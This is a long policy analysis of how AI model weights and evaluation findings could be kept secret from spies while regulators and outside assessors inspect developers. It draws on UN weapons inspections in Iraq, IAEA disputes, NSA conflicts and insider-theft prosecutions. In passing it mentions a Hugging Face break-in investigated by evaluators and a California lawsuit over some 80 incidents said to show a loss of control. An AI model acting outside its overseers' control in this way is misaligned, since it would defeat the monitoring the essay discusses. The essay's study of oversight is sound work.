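- The main computer crime law may not apply to someone who misuses access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for money, because his job allowed him to use the database. A tester who was allowed to open the weights folder could use the same defence.
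- The Espionage Act covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified, with up to ten years in prison for many leaks. Courts have generally required that the government kept the information closely held. That would be easier to show for a model modified in a secret government facility than for one serving customers from a commercial data centre.
- Export rules are unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a control on exports of the most capable closed models' weights, but in May it said that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

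The *Van Buren* ruling gives developers a legal reason for least privilege, in addition to the practical one. An official who breaks into a weights folder that their account is barred from commits a computer crime, but copying the weights may not be a computer crime if the account can already open the folder.

A model that could produce a workable nuclear bomb design might itself contain Restricted Data, and everyone handling its weights would be subject to nuclear secrecy law. There is no public ruling on this.

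Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff are not federal officials, so the Trade Secrets Act doesn't normally apply to them. If they leaked secrets without committing economic espionage or another theft offence, the developer would mainly have to sue for breach of contract, and a small non-profit could never pay for the loss of a model.

### Should governments classify model weights?

Classification would remove the need to prove who profited from a leak. Everyone with access would need a clearance, and the government could set physical security standards for the machines that hold the weights. Congress can extend such rules to private work, as it did with Restricted Data.

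Secrecy law suits model weights better than nuclear science in one respect, because an outsider can work out a physical principle but nobody will independently arrive at the same trillion numbers. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. Training methods are more like physics, since a competitor may soon discover the same ones.

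Classifying AI models as governments classify bomb designs raises serious practical objections. Developers run their models in commercial data centres for customers all over the world, and a model confined to classified networks would be almost impossible to sell. Most foreign employees would lose access to their own work. Classification lasts for years, often ten or more, while a model can look dated within one. Classification would also achieve little for a model whose abilities others had matched and published openly.

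Classifying weights would also make oversight harder. Evaluators without clearances couldn't examine the models, and a developer could refuse to answer an awkward question because the questioner wasn't cleared to hear the answer.

Current classification rules don't cover a developer's own weights, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to cover them, and developers might demand compensation. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a smaller-scale precedent. It allows the government to order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. Several thousand such orders are in force. Officials issue them case by case and must review them every year, which would suit a fast-changing technology better than a permanent rule.

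Something like Safeguards Information would probably suit AI best. It applies to private companies, officials and former officials, and a wilful leak is a crime even if nobody profits from it. Congress also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to apply only the minimum restrictions needed. An AI version could cover the weights of models above some level of danger, along with reports on weaknesses in developers' security. Two years in prison seems too little for leaking the weights of a dangerous model, so the maximum would need to be higher. Classification could then be limited to test questions based on intelligence and any answers that would reveal those questions.

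### The unpublished review framework

In August 2026 the White House said it had discussed the framework for its pre-release review with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to the news site Semafor. Semafor reported no official reason, but the executive order's requirement for classified testing partly explains the decision.

AI safety advocates objected that people can't trust a test they can't see, and that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or check that cars are safe. A Semafor columnist accepted the comparison but thought critics were wrong to suspect a cover-up, because the science of testing models is too immature to leave much to hide. He saw the review mainly as a way to give the government early knowledge of what models can do, which it would want to keep private anyway because that knowledge would help with both carrying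 out cyberattacks and defending against them.

His argument works for test questions and results, but it is much weaker for the rules, such as who decides that a model is covered, on what grounds, and how a developer can appeal. Two of the leading developers had already discussed the framework, so secrecy mainly hides it from the public, smaller companies and foreign governments.

As a partial fix, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to powerful models, while the benchmarks stay classified. Outsiders currently cannot judge whether the government chose those partners for their importance to national infrastructure or for some other reason.

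Bank regulators have also faced a dispute over how much to disclose about their tests. The Federal Reserve publishes the scenarios and results of its annual stress tests, which check whether big banks could survive a crisis. For years it withheld full details of the models that produce the results, partly so that banks couldn't tailor their investments to the test. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and the Fed proposed in 2025 to publish the models. An AI regulator has a better reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them, but it could still publish the scenarios it worries about and the result for each AI model.

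### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

Contracts, rather than secrecy laws, bind private assessors. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The agreements that followed in November contain more detailed limits.

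Transluce has editorial control over its report, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may tell the public if these removals significantly affected its conclusions, and it plans to list the access it asked for and didn't get.

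Apollo Research will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

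If an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a manager ignored a warning, requiring OpenAI to confirm the remark is a sensible protection against gossip and misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI considerable control over the evidence most likely to embarrass its managers, since a warning given in conversation may leave no other record. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. That right helps because if readers learn that OpenAI refused to confirm three statements, they will draw some conclusions.

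The ban on reporting about internal models looks harder to justify. Under Transluce's terms, if OpenAI never released a model, the board committee would learn of a flaw like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, but the public would not. OpenAI could protect its methods by letting assessors describe how a model behaves but not how the company built it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that OpenAI approves the assessors' staff in many cases. Approving staff is a reasonable precaution against spies. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper grounds, provided that OpenAI doesn't use them to exclude its critics.

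Anthropic also sets limits. Under its agreement with METR, employees are told to share information freely except in certain categories, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The exception for architectures is one of the more defensible ones because an architecture is small enough to remember.

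Charnock and colleagues recommend that the right to redact be narrow and that evaluators mark any cut that matters to their conclusions. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, and say an evaluator should be able to take a serious concern to the government if the developer's board fails to deal with it. OpenAI's agreements meet some of these recommendations, but Transluce's published escalation route ends with the board committee.

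### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. All three had pushed OpenAI to work more openly with outside safety researchers.

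The investigation followed a 1 September news article on the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. Hindustan Times reports that company investigators asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI told reporters that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

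OpenAI says that all three fired employees broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking to the reporters. Korbak says a manager told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Wang, by contrast, says the stated reason in her case was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove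 that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published what its investigators found, and the researchers have an interest in denying a leak. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with the researchers but accepts that a company may have legal reasons not to explain a dismissal. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal reported that, a few weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging its meetings.

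A company that finds disappearing messages has a real problem, because both honest and dishonest employees could use them. But the three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Their open letter asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help security, because an unapproved chat is much more suspicious when employees have an approved channel they trust. An embedded regulator would need similar rules, since employees who fear for their jobs will tell an inspector very little.

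Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. Their letter of 29 October also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

### Channels for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws are meant to protect secrets by limiting who hears them. Under American trade secret law, a developer's employee can confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception is of limited use if a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no law.

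California has tried to close that gap with a law on frontier developers. Since January 2026, it has protected safety staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, which matters if they are the only outsiders on site. In the EU, the AI Office has offered an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

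Internal reporting channels work only if managers listen. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to the House letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

Officials also need protection, because a regulator may want to hide its own mistakes. American law protects a federal employee who reveals a serious danger to public safety, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2003, an air marshal named Robert MacLean told a reporter about plans to cut marshals from some flights, and the government later fired him. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the law protected him, because only an agency regulation had banned the disclosure.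 An AI tester who gave a reporter a developer's trade secrets would probably not be protected, because a statute bans that disclosure.

Such a tester could still go to an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can receive both trade secrets and classified information. At the NSA, an employee with an urgent concern can have the inspector general pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Officials may trust this route less since President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

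### Publishing failures without the details

Keeping inspection findings secret can expose the public to risks it doesn't know about. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors learned about the warnings only after the collapse. Publishing them earlier might have caused a run on the bank, but it might also have forced the managers to act sooner.

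Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report every year on its security tests, in which mock attackers try to reach vital equipment at a plant. The commission produces a restricted version that describes the weaknesses and a public version that gives overall results. It also publishes the cover letters to its security inspection reports, so that people living near a plant can learn whether inspectors found a problem without learning how to exploit it.

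The public version of a report can be quite damning. From 2010, staff with high-level British clearances examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, at a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for. A government-led board published yearly reports. In 2019 it disclosed that one product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, some of them old, and concluded that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The board showed readers that Huawei's engineering was poor without publishing a list of exploitable flaws.

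The people who decide what goes in the secret part of a two-part report may use it to hide their own failures. Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee marks its redactions with asterisks, and the law requires each report to state whether anything has been left out. An AI regulator could do the same and have someone outside the inspection team, such as an inspector general, confirm that the public part fairly reflects the full report. It could also limit how long findings stay secret. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it, and a similar limit would stop a developer from keeping a finding secret long after fixing the problem.

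Developers may still hesitate to write things down. Charnock and colleagues warn that a court could order the disclosure of internal documents once a developer has shared them with an evaluator. OpenAI has reason to take this seriously, because California sued it in November 2026, ITPro reported, over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a loss of control. A federal law partly solves this problem for banks. A bank that gives its examiners a document covered by attorney-client privilege can still withhold it from everyone else. Extending the rule to AI regulators would let a developer give them its lawyers' account of an accident without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue.

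## Can an inspector work for their own country's intelligence service?

Yes. In the 1990s, American intelligence officers worked in Iraq as technicians for a United Nations weapons inspectorate. They reportedly used its equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army without telling the inspectorate's leaders. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and the American government had dismissed this as propaganda.

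Secrecy laws offer little protection against an inspector who spies for their own government, because that government would have to prosecute the inspector for following its orders. For AI, the risk could come from American security agencies, which help review American models, or from foreign regulators who ask to see those models.

### What the inspectors in Iraq needed

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its banned missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid much of what it had, and UNSCOM had no intelligence section, so in 1992 the commission asked governments for help. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane and supplied satellite photographs, and at least 40 other countries contributed, according to Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

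In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general who had married into Saddam Hussein's family, defected and described how Iraq concealed its weapons. The units that hid them also guarded Saddam, whom Washington wanted to overthrow. Anyone who listened to their radios to find weapons could therefore also learn how to find him.

Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide commercial radio scanners. UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The scanners picked up warnings that inspectors were coming, but the translations came too late to catch anyone. The recordings showed how Iraq hid things, though Time reports that about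 99% of the material was useless.

In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic monitors that sent intercepted signals to the NSA by satellite. American officials said the Iraqis might have killed an inspector they caught with a scanner. Ritter said the US government wanted sole control of the intelligence.

Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The NSA supplied only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones, and UNSCOM couldn't tell what was missing. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to inspect the raw material. Ritter complained that UNSCOM had received no briefings by the time he resigned in August, according to a Boston Globe article archived by Global Policy Forum.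 American officials said they had cut off only Ritter, who was under investigation over claims that he had given classified information to Israel.

### The hidden antennas

UNSCOM's leaders had approved the scanners, but in March 1999 The Washington Post reported that the United States had also run an operation without their knowledge (Gellman, 1999).

UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The Americans who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid extra antennas inside. Iraqi commanders used microwave links, which send a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop and are hard to intercept from a plane or satellite, but a relay station near the right hilltop could pick up the beam.

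| | Scanners and automatic monitors | Antennas in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Units that hid weapons and guarded Saddam | Ordinary army communications |
| Who at UNSCOM knew | The chairman, his deputy and some inspectors | Only the American deputy, according to Gellman's sources |
| American government's position | Confirmed in January 1999 | Neither confirmed nor denied |

The antennas did nothing for disarmament. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi corps' troop rotation policy. American officials said they had wanted an intelligence source that didn't depend on UNSCOM, which might stop work. They had considered the damage to arms control if anyone found out, but thought that was unlikely to happen.

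An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the encrypted transmissions and reported them to Tehran. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but apparently never got one.

Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi counterintelligence officers were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Vest and Madsen (1999) pointed out that earlier press accounts of American spying through UNSCOM disagreed about which agencies took part and how. But in March 1999 government spokesmen would no longer repeat what a senior American official had told reporters in January, that nobody on the UN teams was an American agent. The central claim is probably true, though some of the details may not be.

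### How the revelations affected inspections

After the first press reports, on 6 January 1999, Butler said UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. The State Department denied working with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) noted in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this wording did not rule out Washington using intelligence for other purposes after inspectors had gathered it to find weapons. Within two days American officials had confirmed the radio eavesdropping. They called the extra information a bonus of little value, but conceded to Time that it could help identify bombing targets.

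Iraq had already stopped the inspections before the revelations, so the revelations didn't end them. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before American and British air strikes in December.

But the revelations made it harder for the inspectors to return. Russia and China had already called for Butler's replacement, and France wanted a system that didn't use officials on loan from governments, as RFE/RL reported. In February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a UN panel then recommended hiring inspectors as UN employees wherever possible. The panel still wanted inspections at least as intrusive as before.

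The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they left. The spying was only one reason for the delay, since Iraq also wanted an end to sanctions.

### Iran's accusations against the nuclear inspectors

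In November 2026, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing secrets to Iran's enemies, as reported in Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The agency did not respond immediately, according to CNC TV Granma's *Irán acusa a la OIEA de compartir información con sus adversarios*.

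A few days later Iran wrote to Grossi about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme and the people in it. Iran asked him to make sure that nobody disclosed or misused what inspectors had learned. Grossi replied on 12 November that the agency would keep strictly to its confidentiality commitments. Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel allied with Iran, published the letters in *AIEA : contenu de 8 lettres et réponses échangées* (2026).

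Iran's complaint about leaks to the press is easier to check. Its foreign ministry spokesman said that Western media repeatedly get the agency's reports before their official release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Confidential reports do reach journalists. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* shows that the Associated Press had seen one by 13 November, the day the agency sent it to member states. But a diplomat from any of the agency's roughly 180 member states could have passed it on.

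Iran also says the agency's findings gave its enemies an excuse for war. It made this argument after Israel attacked in June 2025, according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*, and again in September 2026, when the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. This complaint is about the political use of official findings and could be valid even if nobody leaked a secret.

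No public evidence shows that IAEA staff gave Iranian secrets to the United States or Israel. The air strikes on sites that inspectors had visited don't show it either, because both countries have their own satellites and spies. Israeli agents, for example, stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Still, some of Iraq's accusations turned out to be right, though they sounded like propaganda, as Iran's do.

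Iran has restricted inspections since the 2025 attacks, and the IAEA can't locate about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026). In its letters Iran mainly blames the threat of further attacks, so suspicion of the inspectors is probably a smaller reason.

### Refusing an inspector

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state must consent to each inspector. It can object when the agency proposes someone or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's board can consider the matter.

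States can use their right to reject inspectors to weaken oversight. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of its most experienced group there. To guard against last-minute refusals, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state strike names from the list of inspectors in advance, but the state can't remove anyone from the team once it has notice of an inspection.

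If AI developers get a right to object to a regulator's staff, that right could likewise end once an inspection begins. It would also help only if the developer had a reason to suspect someone. UNSCOM's leaders, for example, thought the Americans who built the relays were ordinary technicians.

### Checking a fact without seeing everything

The IAEA's standard agreement also limits where inspectors can go. On routine visits they can see only records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on for each site. This protects secrets but also makes it easier for a state to hide nuclear work. Before 1991, Iraq did secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they had no right to enter.

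The agency responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access but lets a state ask for "managed access" to protect sensitive information. The Chemical Weapons Convention describes how managed access can work in a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit a chemical test to checking whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors don't learn a company's recipe. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so this version of managed access has had little testing against a state determined to cheat.

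The convention also allows inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random. An AI regulator could do the same with training records. If a developer has 200 records and ten of them show a breach of the rules, an inspector who picks 20 at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten, while the other 180 records stay private. The developer must not know in advance which records will be picked, and the regulator needs some way to confirm that the list of 200 is complete.

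Nuclear specialists have gone further with "information barriers". A detector measures the radiation from a warhead but shows the inspector only a green or red light, because the full measurements could reveal the warhead's design. The host country has to trust that the device contains no hidden transmitter, which it might doubt after the antennas in Iraq. The inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the light.

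*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar devices for AI chips. A chip could report how much computing power a training run used without revealing the training code. If a law applied above 10²⁶ operations, the regulator might need to know only whether a run had passed that threshold. O'Gara and colleagues warn that these mechanisms might have to resist tampering by states, and that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance. Changing chips takes years, so these mechanisms wouldn't help an inspector soon.

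### Should intelligence agencies review AI models?

The NSA already decides which American models are capable enough for the government's pre-release review. Its staff know how foreign hackers work, and much of that knowledge is classified. It also has cleared experts and secure buildings, which CAISI could hardly afford on its small budget. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the centre's chief executive chaired the board that published the reports criticizing Huawei.

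But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so, just as it would help criminals. There is no public evidence that the agency has used a model under review in its own operations. The review framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it forbids such use.

The conflict is clearest when a test exposes a flaw in widely used software. The government could tell the software's maker, or keep the flaw secret and exploit it. Federal agencies weigh such choices through a joint process, with the NSA as its secretariat. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. By then, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw had leaked, and others soon used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A capable model might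 find many such flaws during a 30-day review.

An older dispute involved both the NSA and NIST, which now advises on the AI review. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, and one of the methods in it had been promoted by the NSA. Researchers showed the next year that whoever chose that method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013 press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had done this deliberately. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. A developer that remembers this may hesitate to install monitoring software from either agency.

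Critics of an NSA-led review have also raised objections unrelated to spying. Hatheway argues that intelligence agencies would concentrate on national security and neglect privacy and the reliability of information. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* for leaving testing to CAISI, because a government that can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions. His example is political pressure over model outputs, but a company waiting for approval would also find it hard to refuse a request for extra data.

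The government is also a customer of AI developers. RUSI describes how the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company and the Defense Department disagreed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI also suggests that developers may offer access to win government contracts, and that this would make them less likely to complain if officials used the access for something else.

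### Foreign customers and foreign regulators

An American spy inside an American developer might want customers' conversations more than model weights. Many customers are foreigners, and some probably work for foreign governments. American law already lets intelligence agencies demand foreigners' messages from American companies under court-approved procedures. An embedded regulator with access to customer records could give the agencies a way around those procedures. Most safety inspections don't need identifiable conversations, so the regulator's account should block access to them by default. If it doesn't, foreign customers might switch to another country's models. RUSI expects tighter American control to push more countries toward open models, including Chinese ones, which they can run themselves.

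To Washington, officials at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute are foreign government employees asking to see American secrets. Their governments also want stronger domestic AI industries. RUSI reports that BAE Systems and other companies plan a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to build up European AI. Allies have faced suspicion before. Vest and Madsen wrote that countries with business interests in Iraq, notably France and Russia, had used UNSCOM inspectors as spies for their own ends.

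No public evidence shows that an AI regulator in London or Brussels has passed an American developer's secrets to a national intelligence service, but some precautions would still be sensible. The Commission employs experts on loan from member states, who remain employees of their home governments. The AI Office could apply the UN panel's advice on Iraq by keeping these experts away from source code and using its own staff instead. Article 92 of the AI Act, on evaluations, doesn't give developers a right to reject individual officials. The Commission could offer developers a limited right to do so, with a deadline for objections and a replacement for any official rejected, as the IAEA does for states.

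### Using an agency's knowledge without giving it the model

Blix's rule for Iraq would also suit AI testing. The NSA could write secret test questions and lend experts to CAISI, which would run the tests and give the NSA only the results it needs to judge the danger. The experts would report only to CAISI while they worked there. The government could also forbid using a model for intelligence operations while it is under review, and require testers to report any software flaw they find to the company that can fix it.

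Separation has drawbacks. It could slow the response to an urgent threat, and CAISI would need more cleared staff of its own. An expert who returned to the NSA would also still remember what a model did. In 2013 a presidential review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead integrated its offensive and defensive work more closely, arguing that people who break into systems and people who protect them learn from each other.

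Rules alone may not be enough either. In 1991 Ekeus found that American team leaders were reporting directly to Washington and stopped this, but American agencies reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relays a few years later. An AI developer is in a stronger position than UNSCOM was because it can run the model on its own servers and keep its own record of every question inspectors ask, though it would need some cleared staff to read any classified questions.

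## How much risk do regulators add to the risk from developers' own staff?

Regulators probably add little risk at a developer where hundreds of employees can access its secrets, but considerably more at one that has cut that number to a few dozen. Nobody knows how often spies succeed in recruiting regulators or developers' staff, so any precise figure is a guess, but simple arithmetic can still show which facts matter most.

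Developers' own staff already pose a risk. In the two best-known cases of suspected theft from AI developers, the suspects were engineers, although neither currently stands convicted of spying.

### The cases against Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, more than 1,000 according to his second indictment. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom networking card, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. There is no public sign that he took model weights.

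According to the first indictment, he pasted text from the files into a notes app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern scanned his badge at Google so he would seem to be in the office, according to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google apparently noticed his uploads only in December 2023, when he sent more files from China.

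In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge threw out the espionage counts in August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. For example, Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme months after most of the copying.

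The trade secret convictions stand, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The maximum for each count is ten years, but the standard range in his case was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The American government has also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding's sentence might deter an official considering a bribe less than the ten-year maximum would.

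Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, of bugging an executive conference room. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder there, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, where it had been for about two days. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he and his family were due to fly to Saudi Arabia on one-way tickets. Early forensic reviews found no evidence that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*.

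The evidence of a foreign link is suggestive at most. The government says Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. The Saudi consulate also offered to pay his full bond, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. According to a court filing reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. But AI engineers get many job offers, and consulates often help jailed citizens.

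In November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another country, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. The judge still ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was no spy story before the court, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial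 is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers want a delay.

OpenAI discussed research, product plans and business strategy in the conference room. An embedded regulator who attended such meetings would hear the same information without needing a recorder.

### How developers and the government are responding

Foreign spies are targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, named Russia and the Persian Gulf states as well as China as sources of the threat. Anthropic told investors that people have tried to get jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed groups could put pressure on its employees after they join.

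Developers have started to adopt the security practices of intelligence agencies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

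These measures are recent, and some began when security was weak. Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that staff had raised concerns about its security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. NDTV reported that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working.

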